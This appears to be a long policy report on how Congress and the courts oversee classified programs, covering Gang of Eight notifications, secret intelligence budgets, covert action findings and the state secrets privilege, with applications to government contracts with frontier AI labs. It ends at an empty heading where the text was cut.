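Congress has set stricter rules for controlled access programs, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to the Pentagon's special access programs. An agency must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the party leaders of both chambers before starting one or adding a compartment to it. The director of national intelligence must brief them on every such program at least twice a year. Since December 2024, agencies have generally had to give notice before moving a capability out of one of these programs, for example into a special access program. If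 the NSA put a lab's model into a new compartment, a few dozen legislators should hear that the compartment existed.

### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve each one in a finding, a document stating that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action. In an emergency, the president can put the finding in writing up to 48 hours after the decision, but a finding cannot approve something that has already happened or that breaks the law. No covert action may aim to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

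The intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the action begins. If the president decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, only the Gang of Eight needs to receive it. This group consists of each party's leader in each chamber and its top member on each intelligence committee.

Congress created this exception in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. President Jimmy Carter had told neither committee in advance about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, so that at least somebody in Congress would know. Congress meant the exception for rare cases.

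A president who tells nobody in Congress in advance must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In 1991 the legislators who negotiated the current law took this to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush said he expected to meet that deadline but reserved a constitutional right to take longer.

In 1986 the Senate committee's leaders and the CIA's director, William Casey, agreed that the committee would be told before a continuing covert operation first supplied significant military equipment. They reportedly reached this agreement several months after President Reagan signed a secret finding to send missiles to Iran (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Congress learned of the missile sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them.

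### What the eight can do

In 2006, Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues. The eight members also cannot veto a covert action, and the CIA can usually begin one with money from a reserve fund that Congress has already approved.

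The eight leaders can object, and a president may hesitate to go ahead without them. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House committee, said he had once complained to President George W. Bush and got a policy changed. The sponsors of the 1980 law also expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees should be told, but the Congressional Research Service found no committee rules for making that decision.

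Officials sometimes tell even fewer people. *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012), a Congressional Research Service report, describes oral briefings, usually limited to the leaders of the two intelligence committees, on sensitive activities that are not covert action. No statute provides for this practice, which rests on custom.

### The Rockefeller letter

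In October 2001 President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain communications between the United States and other countries without a court order. The targets were suspected members of al-Qaeda and affiliated groups. The agency also collected phone and email records in bulk.

A year later, 13 of the 15 members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and 18 of the 20 on the House committee still did not know about the program. The two committees were then jointly investigating the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks, including the NSA's. These figures come from Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014), *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*, a memo by people who had worked for the senator and are sympathetic to him, but who cite hearing records for the dates and for who attended the briefings.

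Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003. After his second briefing on the program, that July, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter, which Cheney did not answer. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel on his own, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities."

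Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after *The New York Times* had revealed the program and officials had claimed that Congress supported it. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, responded by telling reporters that senators have "significant tools" to influence the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). Cheney later dismissed the letter as Rockefeller's attempt to protect himself and said that nobody at the briefings had objected (The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*).

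Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have done much more to press his objections than send one letter that went unanswered. But Rockefeller was in the minority party and could not order an inquiry. Cheney's account may also be accurate, but it does not show that Rockefeller agreed, because a senator who does not understand a program may well stay silent when briefed on it.

Officials can treat members' silence as approval. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that part of the surveillance program was legal, and officials hurriedly briefed the Gang of Eight. A leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general says the agency's director, Michael Hayden, decided to continue partly because the members he had briefed were supportive.

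Publicity did more than the notification law to widen access. In March 2006, three months after the newspaper story, the White House agreed to let a subcommittee of seven senators oversee the program. In May, all the committee's members and three staff members gained some access, but the Democrats' lawyer did not.

The Gang of Eight exception probably never applied to the surveillance program. In 2009 Dennis Blair, President Obama's first director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that the program was not a covert action and should not have been subject to the exception's limits, according to Secrecy News, a Federation of American Scientists publication. He took the same view of the CIA's detention program.

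A senator briefed on an AI program would be in much the same position as Rockefeller. Few legislators could judge a model's error rate from a short oral briefing, and most of the people who could help them would be staff or outside experts.

### The inquiry into CIA detention

The CIA first briefed leaders of the intelligence committees on its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after its officers had waterboarded a prisoner. Most committee members learned about the program four years later, on the day President Bush acknowledged it publicly.

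The Senate committee began a full inquiry in March 2009. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of over 6,700 pages. The committee approved the report in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages two years later. It concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress, the White House and others inaccurate information about how well its interrogation methods worked. The CIA disputed many of the findings, and Republican critics objected that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved.

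The staff had to read the records on a computer network the CIA provided. In early 2014, CIA employees searched the part of it reserved for the committee because they suspected the staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files or caused others to do so. The director, John Brennan, apologized to the committee's leaders. A review board he set up recommended disciplining no one.

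This inquiry is the best evidence that a determined committee can examine a secret program in depth, but it began two months after President Obama had ended the program. If Congress took as long to investigate a classified AI system, it would probably be studying a model that the agency had already replaced.

### The 2010 reforms

In 2010 Congress tightened the rules on limited briefings. The president must now tell every member of the intelligence committees when only the Gang of Eight has received a finding, and give them a general description of it. The president must also record which legislators received the finding and when. Notice of a finding, and the reasons for limiting access to it, must be in writing.

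After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to all committee members or give the Gang of Eight written reasons for continuing to restrict it. The U.S. Code sets no limit on how often the president can renew the restriction.

The House Intelligence Committee's version of the bill would have let the committees, instead of the president, decide when to limit a briefing. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress adopted the Senate's milder version.

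The reforms make it harder to keep committee members entirely unaware of a covert action, but they are less help to members in judging it, because a "general description" could be a sentence or two.

### The Iran strikes of 2026

Hours after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the White House said Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called the Gang of Eight beforehand and reached seven of its members. According to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*, he had also briefed the group four days earlier. In January, officials briefed the group only after American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

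Republican congressman Thomas Massie accused President Trump of committing "acts of war unauthorized by Congress." Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes* cites the Harvard Kennedy School as saying that notifying the Gang of Eight is not formal congressional approval.

The covert-action law does not appear to have applied, since the United States openly acknowledged the strikes. Officials have come to use the Gang of Eight as a general channel for sensitive news. The covert-action law did not require Rubio to mention that the military was using Anthropic's model to help choose targets. That use was a matter for other committees, if any.

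### Which rule would cover a classified AI contract?

An ordinary purchase of an AI model is not covert action, because it gives the government a tool and does not by itself influence conditions abroad. Keeping the contract secret does not change this, because the definition concerns hidden influence on foreign events. The law also excludes traditional military activities, routine support for them, and activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence.

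Using a model could still be covert action. If the CIA had a lab's model write posts for fake social media accounts in another country, the operation would need a finding. The finding would probably not have to name the lab, because the requirement to disclose any plan to use outside parties seems to exempt government contractors. Adding the model to an operation the president had already approved would require a new notice only if it counted as a significant change or undertaking. The president would have to consider, for example, whether it cost a lot or put lives at risk.

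A contract with an intelligence agency, such as the NSA's with Anthropic, is more likely to fall under the general duty to report intelligence activities. That duty includes contractors' work because it covers work done "for or on behalf of" an agency. However, the written notice requirement depends on whether the activity is "significant."

Under a 2017 directive, each intelligence agency decides for itself whether an activity must be reported to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The agency should normally notify the committees within 14 days of its final decision that the activity is reportable, and the 14 days do not begin until it makes that decision.

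The directive's examples of what is reportable include new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones, so a model that finds unknown software flaws for the NSA to exploit might well qualify. A chatbot that helps summarize reports probably would not, though it could affect thousands of analysts. A widespread failure in a system that collects intelligence is also reportable. It is less clear whether an agency would have to report a model that only analyzed intelligence and often misread it.

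Giving intelligence agencies some discretion is reasonable because they buy software constantly, and a committee notified of every update would struggle to find the important ones. An agency also knows best how it intends to use a model, but its managers may consider the model routine because they are already used to it.

Military contracts generally fall outside these rules. The armed services and appropriations committees oversee military activities, and the Pentagon does not usually tell them in advance about each sensitive activity that supports a larger operation. The stricter notice rules for special access programs apply only if the lab's model is part of one.

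The boundary between military and intelligence work is also unclear. Military units call some activities "operational preparation of the environment," which can include scouting a target or secretly collecting intelligence before an operation. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has worried that the military overuses this label and so avoids the intelligence committees. Different committees could therefore oversee two identical AI models that study satellite images of a port, depending on who runs them and why.

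### Who in Congress is responsible for AI?

No committee has authority over all of the government's work with frontier AI labs. Congress divided responsibilities among its committees by agency and subject long before these partnerships existed.

| Government activity | Main committees |
|---|---|
| NSA or CIA use of a model | The intelligence committees, and the defense committees for parts of the NSA's work |
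| Pentagon agreements for classified networks | The armed services committees |
| Tests at the Commerce Department's AI center | Senate Commerce and House Science |
| Export controls on a model | Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs |
| Funding for any of these | The appropriations committees |

The NSA and a civilian center in the Commerce Department both test frontier models, so a member of the Senate Commerce Committee might know how the center tests a model but not what the NSA has found in it. Intelligence committee members could see the NSA's findings but may know little about the center's budget or independence.

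This confusion existed before AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) noted that overlapping counterterrorism missions had occasionally made it unclear whether the intelligence or defense committees were responsible. Congress tries to reduce the problem by giving some defense committee members seats on the intelligence committees. These members can spot connections, but they may not be free to share what they learn with everyone on their other committee.

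Congress has also tried to prevent gaps in oversight between committees. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires the same 30-day notice to congressional leaders for programs anywhere in government that are similar to special access programs, including ones set up at the president's direction. This could cover a secret AI project run from the White House, but only if its secrecy resembled that of a special access program.

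### What committees can do with their powers

Defenders of the present system say Congress has stronger powers than the right to be notified. Committees can refuse to fund a program, delay a nomination or subpoena documents. An intelligence committee that hears a rumor about a model can ask the agency for its test results, even if the agency doesn't consider the work significant.

These powers are considerable, but a committee usually needs a majority to use them. In early 2006 Rockefeller and the other Democrats on his committee asked Roberts for an inquiry into the NSA's surveillance program, but they got only the subcommittee. A majority from the president's party has less reason to look for embarrassing failures. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to Curlee (2026), *After Good Faith*, so from January they will decide which subpoenas to issue. The order directing contractors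 to consult the White House before they answer Congress could still hinder a subpoena.

Congress can also publish classified information without an agency's consent. Under the resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee, the committee can vote to release such information and then notify the president. If the president does not object in writing within five days, the committee may publish it. If the president objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in 2018 to release, with President Trump's approval, a Republican memo on the surveillance of a former adviser to his campaign.

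The Senate has apparently never used its procedure to publish a secret over a president's objection. Senators may fear that agencies would tell them less afterward, or that they themselves would misjudge the harm of publishing. The possibility of a vote still gives the committee some leverage when it negotiates with an agency over declassification. That leverage would be most useful for declassifying information such as a model's overall error rate, which voters could understand and which might reveal little to an enemy.

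## How does Congress approve secret spending?

Congress approves secret spending by passing public laws that refer to secret lists of programs and sums. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only when a law appropriates it. The same clause requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money "from time to time." But a 1949 law allows the CIA to account for confidential spending "solely on the certificate of the Director," so the director's signature can replace a published account.

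### Why taxpayers cannot sue

A taxpayer named William Richardson asked the courts to strike down the 1949 provision and to stop the Treasury from presenting its yearly accounts as if they met the Constitution's requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, in *United States v. Richardson* (1974).

A person can sue in federal court only over their own injury. Richardson complained only that he could not get a document showing what the CIA received and spent, and the majority held that the whole public shared that grievance. The court therefore never decided whether the CIA's secret accounts are constitutional.

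Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and took this as a sign that the matter belonged to Congress and ultimately to voters. That answer is awkward because Richardson's complaint was that voters lacked the information. Justice Potter Stewart argued in dissent that the Constitution entitled citizens to the accounts, so withholding them was enough of an injury for a citizen to sue.

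In 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that campaign finance law required a group to disclose, even though millions of people shared their interest in it. Some scholars think this ruling weakened *Richardson*, but the Court relied on *Richardson* in 2013 and 2024, according to Go Syfert's digest of later citations, *United States v. Richardson*. A taxpayer who sued today over secret spending on AI would probably lose for the same reason Richardson did, unless Congress passed a law giving the public a right to the figures.

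### The Manhattan Project

The project that built the first atomic bombs cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. The Army hid most of the money in large, vague War Department accounts with names such as "Expediting Production." Members of Congress voted for these accounts without knowing what the money was for.

In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, asked about the Manhattan Project's factories. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him the project was an important secret, and Truman dropped the inquiry. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June. By then the project had a working reactor in Tennessee. After a member of the House Appropriations Committee threatened to question the spending publicly, he and four other members visited the Tennessee site in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test.

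The case for secrecy was about as strong as it can be, because the United States was at war and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But informing only a few legislators did not keep the secret from Stalin, who knew more about the bomb than nearly all of Congress did because the Soviet Union had spies inside the project.

### Two published totals

The government now publishes two intelligence budget totals each year. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and for the strategic work of other agencies, such as the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. A 2007 law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the national program's appropriation within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, according to the *IC Budget* page of the director's office. A later law also requires disclosure of the amount requested.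 The Pentagon publishes the military program's total, though no law requires it to.

| Program | Requested for 2026 | Appropriated for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | $81.9 billion | $78.1 billion | $81.9 billion |
| Military Intelligence Program | $33.6 billion | $30.9 billion | $50 billion |

The 2026 figures come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The Pentagon asked for 49% more for military intelligence in 2027 than it had a year earlier, and explained only that the figure matched the secretary of war's priorities. The totals don't show how much of the money is for AI. ODNI ruled out any further disclosure of classified figures when it published the national request in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National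 Intelligence Program* (2026).

Secret military spending goes well beyond intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counted $89.9 billion for "classified programs" in the Pentagon's 2025 budget request, or 10.6% of the total. Some of this money also appears in the two intelligence totals, so adding the figures would count it twice. The Department of the Air Force also requested $45.1 billion in "pass-through" money, which one organization requests and another uses. Some members of Congress complain that this makes the Air Force's budget look much larger than it is.

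In 2013 The Washington Post published parts of that year's secret intelligence budget, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The government had disclosed only the total request, $52.6 billion. The leaked pages showed $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the agency that runs spy satellites. They also showed that the NSA expected to pay telecommunications companies $278 million that year for access to their networks. A similar line in today's budget would show what the spy agencies pay AI labs.

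Officials defend publishing only a single total by arguing that a hostile government could spot a new program from a sudden jump in one agency's budget. This argument is strong for a narrow budget line such as the telecommunications payments, but much weaker for the total of an agency that spends billions on thousands of things. The commission on the September 11 attacks wanted the government to publish each agency's total as well, but Congress required only the overall figure.

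### What an annex is, and who reads it

The public text of an intelligence authorization bill gives few dollar amounts. Section 102 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, as introduced in the House, refers to a "classified schedule of authorizations" that lists them. The intelligence committee also writes a classified annex explaining what it wants agencies to do with the money. The yearly defense appropriations bill, which provides most intelligence money, also has a classified annex.

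The schedule is legally binding because the act adopts it by reference. An explanatory annex usually has the same status as an ordinary committee report. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that spending instructions in such reports do not legally bind an agency, though an agency that ignores them risks trouble with Congress. Congress can also give an annex the force of law, as it did in the defense authorization act for 1991.

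House members who do not sit on the intelligence committee can normally read its annex in the committee's secure rooms after signing a secrecy oath. They can't take a copy away, and their personal staff generally can't read it with them. These members depend on committee staff, who helped write the annex, to explain it.

Most members don't go to read the classified part of the intelligence bill. The Boston Globe reported in 2006 that nearly all House members had voted on that year's bill without reading that part. Reading it takes up a busy legislator's time, and legislators can't use what they learn in a speech or discuss it with voters.

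### A secret purchase of computing power

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to officials who spoke to the reporters of the New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Part of the money was for data centers able to run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need special liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. Without them, the CIA and NSA could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The request would normally go through these steps:

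1. The agencies send the committees a classified justification, which should explain what they want to buy and why.
2. The intelligence committees decide how much to authorize and put the amount in the classified schedule. The House committee approved its 2027 bill in July, with more money for access to frontier AI, according to Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.
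3. The appropriations committees decide how much to provide. The House committee approved its defense bill in June by 34 votes to 27, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Senate appropriators were still working from a draft dated November 15, more than six weeks into the fiscal year.
4. Each chamber votes on the whole bill. A member who objects only to the chips has to vote against about $1.1 trillion of other spending or find a way to propose an amendment without revealing a secret.
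5. Once the money is law, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services build the data centers. These must be physically separate from commercial ones, so the agencies would wait a long time even after a quick vote.

It is unclear whether the $9 billion chip request is part of the published requests for 2027 or an addition to them. It is also not publicly known whether Congress has agreed to it. By contrast, a public summary of the Senate bill, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, mentions a $48 million increase for work on F-16 fighters, which is about 0.5% of the chip request.

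The administration started buying before the vote. It was also reprogramming $800 million, which means using money that Congress had approved for another purpose. The full House and Senate do not vote on such changes. The law generally allows intelligence agencies to reprogram money only for a higher priority and an unforeseen need, and only after notifying the committees. *Senate Report 119-51*, on the 2026 intelligence bill, describes a provision that holds national intelligence funds to the limits already in the National Security Act.

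The Pentagon also asks the defense committees for permission before it makes larger changes. Defense Daily reported one 20-page request to move $641 million among military intelligence programs. This practice rests mainly on custom, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot veto executive actions without passing a law. Agencies still tend to respect a refusal because they will need the same committees' support the next year.

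The process gives the committees a reasonable chance to question the price of the chips and whether the agencies need them. The committees learn less about what the agencies will do with the chips, because the same chips can run a translation tool and later a hacking tool.

### Who controls the money

Many people who study intelligence think appropriators have more control over the agencies in practice than the committees created to oversee them. By law, intelligence money must be both authorized and appropriated. But Congress routinely declares in defense appropriations acts that the intelligence money in them counts as authorized until an intelligence authorization act passes. Congress passed no intelligence authorization act for fiscal years 2006 to 2009, and the agencies kept operating, which they could not have done for four years without appropriations.

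An agency that dislikes a decision by the intelligence committees can therefore appeal to the appropriators. The September 11 commission suggested that each chamber consider giving a single committee the power both to authorize and to appropriate money for intelligence. The Senate voted in 2004 to set up a separate appropriations subcommittee for intelligence, but never set it up.

Appropriators have little time to examine individual programs. The Senate's defense subcommittee held six hearings on the military and intelligence budgets in the spring of 2025, before the full committee approved an $852.5 billion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. The intelligence committees have more time and expertise to judge whether a program is legal and effective, and they can influence appropriators by sharing what they find.

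The administration has also tried to fund more of the military outside the yearly process. President Trump's 2027 defense request relied on a separate $350 billion bill, an approach that House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated." In November, Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending into their own yearly bill. This lets them review that spending every year.

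### Contracts that produce less paperwork

After Congress provides the money, the type of contract affects how much anyone can learn about what it bought. The Pentagon's award notice described OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal as an other transaction agreement, a flexible contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, and Anthropic described its own deal the same way. Google's and xAI's prototype deals that year very probably took the same form, since they came from the same office with the same $200 million ceiling.

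A company that receives a large ordinary contract without competition often has to certify its costs. Other transaction agreements usually don't require this, so auditors have less to check the price against. The Government Accountability Office generally has a right to see the records of prototype agreements above $5 million, but the law exempts companies that had no other agreement in the previous year that allowed a government audit. This could exempt an AI lab new to government work.

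The rules in force in 2025 required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees before making prototype agreements worth more than $500 million. The four labs' agreements were worth up to $800 million together, but each fell well below the threshold.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, defended these agreements to a House subcommittee in May 2026. He wrote that his office had cut the time needed to award one from years to as little as 45 days (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Speed matters when a model can become outdated within months, and ordinary procurement rules might well have deterred companies that had never sold to the military. A committee can still demand to see an agreement, but these agreements generate fewer routine documents that might alert it to a problem.

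### Accounts that agencies may alter

Agencies also publish yearly financial statements. In 2018 the board that sets federal accounting rules issued Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56 (SFFAS 56), which lets agencies alter those statements to protect classified activities. An agency may, for example, move a sum from one line to another if its overall result stays the same. It may also report a whole unit in another organization's accounts instead of its own, which can change the totals of both. The board can also issue classified interpretations that permit other changes.

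Every agency must state that accounting standards allow it to alter its public financial statements to protect secrets, whether or not it has done so. Readers cannot tell which statements have been altered. This protects secrets well, because a notice that appeared only on altered statements would show a spy where to look. It also makes the public statements an unreliable source for what an agency spent on AI. The standard does not permit agencies to give Congress false figures, and cleared auditors can still examine the real accounts.

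Even real accounts can be hard to check when few people are allowed to know what a program does. Gioino (2026) reports in *Former CIA official with Top Secret clearance admits to $194 million fraud* that David Rush, a former senior CIA official, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to a fraud of about $194 million. He agreed to give up 298 gold bars and about $40 million in cash. According to people familiar with the investigation quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold allegedly created fake ‘black box’ spy*, Rush had brought two colleagues into a fake special access program, which prevented them from discussing it with others, and persuaded one to send it millions of dollars through a sham contract.

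The CIA's own investigators found signs of the crimes and alerted the FBI, so an internal check eventually worked. Congress would have had little chance of catching Rush by reading an annex, because an annex lists the programs that agencies report, not the invoices behind them.

The White House's budget office reviews secret spending before Congress does, and it may also have trouble getting answers. Raw Story's *CIA stonewalls the White House as the probe into its black budget* (2026) repeated another outlet's report that the CIA was resisting the office's review of intelligence spending. A secondhand report is thin evidence for such a serious claim, but if it is true, the CIA was withholding spending details from officials who work for the president and help write the agency's budget.

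## Can a court examine classified conduct?

A court can examine classified conduct, and federal judges do not need a security clearance to read secret files. But a civil case about a secret program often ends before a judge decides whether anyone broke the law, because any of three rules can end it.

| Barrier | When it ends a case | Whom it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The person suing cannot show that the program harmed them. | Someone who suspects that a secret AI model flagged them for surveillance |
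| *Totten* bar | The claim depends on a secret agreement that the government will not admit exists. | A lab seeking payment for covert intelligence work |
| State secrets privilege | The parties cannot argue the case fairly or safely without secret evidence. | People harmed by a lab's model in a classified program |

### Proving an injury

William Richardson, the taxpayer who wanted to see the CIA's accounts, lost because the whole public shared his grievance. People who think a secret program has singled them out have a different problem because they usually can't prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the NSA was probably intercepting their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing, since they could not show that any interception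 was "certainly impending."

Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, had better evidence because in 2004 the government mistakenly gave its lawyers a Top Secret document that reportedly showed the NSA had listened to their calls. An appeals court ruled that the charity could not use the document, or even its lawyers' memories of it. The charity later won damages using public evidence, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2012 because Congress had not allowed such claims against the government.

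A person wrongly flagged by an AI model on a classified network would probably never find out. A lab that loses a contract has an obvious injury, but even companies sometimes lack standing. Bloomberg Law's *Percipient.ai's Software Protest Blocked by Full Fed. Cir* (2025) reports that an AI developer could not challenge an intelligence agency's refusal to consider its product. The court based its ruling on who may protest a government purchase, not on secrecy.

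### Suing over a secret contract

In 1861 President Lincoln hired William Lloyd to spy on the Confederacy for $200 a month. The government reimbursed only his expenses. After Lloyd died, Enoch Totten, the administrator of his estate, sued for the wages. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1875 because the contract's existence was itself a secret.

In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), two people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War sued for the lifetime support they said the agency had promised. The Supreme Court unanimously applied *Totten* and stressed that it is separate from the state secrets privilege. Under *Totten*, a judge does not weigh the evidence or ask how badly the person suing needs it.

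The Pentagon has announced its agreements with AI labs, so *Totten* would probably not bar an ordinary lawsuit over payment under one of them. It could bar a suit by a lab that had secretly helped the CIA with a covert operation. A company can partly protect itself by demanding payment in advance.

### The *Reynolds* case

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued for negligence and asked for the official accident report and the survivors' statements.

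The secretary of the Air Force claimed a privilege to withhold the documents. Another official said releasing the material would harm national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The government offered to let the widows question the surviving crew instead. When the trial judge asked to read the report privately, the government refused, so he treated the widows' claim of negligence as proved and awarded them $225,000.

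In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse the award without reading the report. It held that judges must not leave control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers," but should not insist on seeing a document when other facts show a reasonable danger that producing it would expose military secrets. The widows later settled for $170,000.

The daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It attributed the crash to an engine fire and showed that the plane lacked heat shields that Air Force orders required. It contained no technical account of the secret equipment. The report would have helped the widows and embarrassed the Air Force.

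The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the government had deceived the Supreme Court. An appeals court refused in *Herring v. United States* (2005). Reopening a final judgment for fraud on the court required proof of something close to deliberate perjury, and the judges thought the Air Force could honestly have meant that details of how a B-29 worked would help an enemy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

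That interpretation is possible, since the B-29 was then an important bomber. But nobody established that releasing the report in 1950 would have caused harm, because no judge read it at the time. The case that created the modern test is therefore poor evidence that the test works.

### How the privilege works

The privilege belongs to the government, so a lab can neither claim it nor waive it. A case normally goes through these steps:

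1. The head of the department that controls the information considers it personally and makes a formal claim. Under a 2009 Justice Department policy, the attorney general must also approve.
2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. A classification marking is not enough by itself. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the claim.
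3. If the claim succeeds, the evidence stays out, however badly the other side needs it.
4. The case continues without the evidence if it can. The judge dismisses it if the person suing can no longer prove their claim, if the defendant loses a valid defense, or if a trial would carry too great a risk of revealing secrets.

A defendant can win by arguing that secrecy prevents it from defending itself. Before accepting this argument, a judge should check that the secret defense is valid, which usually means reading the evidence.

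### What the later cases mean for companies

In 2007 five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government joined the case and claimed the state secrets privilege before the company had answered the complaint. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), an appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five. The majority had read the government's secret evidence and concluded that even if the men relied only on public facts, the company's defense would risk exposing secrets. The dissenters would have let the case proceed and ruled on each piece of evidence as it came up.

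People who sued a lab over its model's role in a wrongful strike could lose for the same reason. They might be able to show from news reports that the military used the model, but the lab's defense could depend on classified details of how officers used it.

A lawsuit over classified conduct can have a better chance of proceeding when some of that conduct is already public. Two former detainees and the family of a third, who had died in custody, sued James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists who designed the CIA's interrogation program as contractors. The Senate's published summary had already exposed much of the program, and the government withheld some evidence without asking the judge to dismiss the whole case. The psychologists settled in 2017.

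*United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), by contrast, upheld the government's claim of secrecy. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner whom the CIA had waterboarded, wanted Mitchell and Jessen to testify for a Polish investigation into a secret CIA prison. A European court had already found that he was held in Poland, but the Supreme Court ruled that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation. By the same reasoning, a lab's engineer might be unable to confirm in court what newspapers had widely reported about a model.

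In *FBI v. Fazaga*, decided the next day, three Muslim men in California alleged that an informant had spied on them because of their religion. They relied on a surveillance law that lets judges examine some evidence privately to decide whether surveillance was legal. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this law does not replace the privilege. It did not decide whether the case had to end, and in 2024 an appeals court revived the religious claims.

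#### Immunity

Congress can also protect a company directly. After *The New York Times* revealed the NSA's warrantless surveillance, customers brought dozens of suits against telephone companies. A 2008 law required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had either acted on a written assurance that the program was lawful or not helped. Judges could check whether evidence supported the certification, but the public might not learn which of the two reasons applied. An appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

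It is fair to protect a company that responds to an official request in an emergency and cannot check whether the request is legal. But immunity gives companies less reason to question such requests. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of Qwest, said he had turned down an NSA request because he thought it was illegal, so refusal was possible. Customers could still sue the government, but the best-known case, *Jewel v. NSA*, eventually failed too.

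The 2008 law would not protect a lab merely for selling a model to the Pentagon. A lab might instead use the contractor defense from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). This defense protects the maker of faulty military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A lab that designed its own general-purpose model would struggle to meet the first condition. If the specifications were secret, though, the lab might get the case dismissed by arguing that secrecy prevented it from presenting this defense.

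#### When the contractor and the government sue each other

After the Pentagon cancelled the A-12 stealth plane, it demanded the return of about $1.35 billion in advance payments. The contractors sought about $1.2 billion more from the government, arguing that it had caused their delays by failing to share what it knew about stealth technology. A court could not judge that defense without exposing military secrets.

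In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that each side had accepted the risk that secrets would make a dispute impossible to judge. It therefore left both sides where they were when the suit began, so the companies kept the advance payments and got nothing more. The parties settled in 2014, and the companies provided about $400 million in aircraft and other goods and services.

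If a lab and an agency disagreed about why a secret model had failed, the outcome could depend on which side already had the money. A lab that is paid as it works would be much safer than one that waits for a final payment.

### How often the claims succeed

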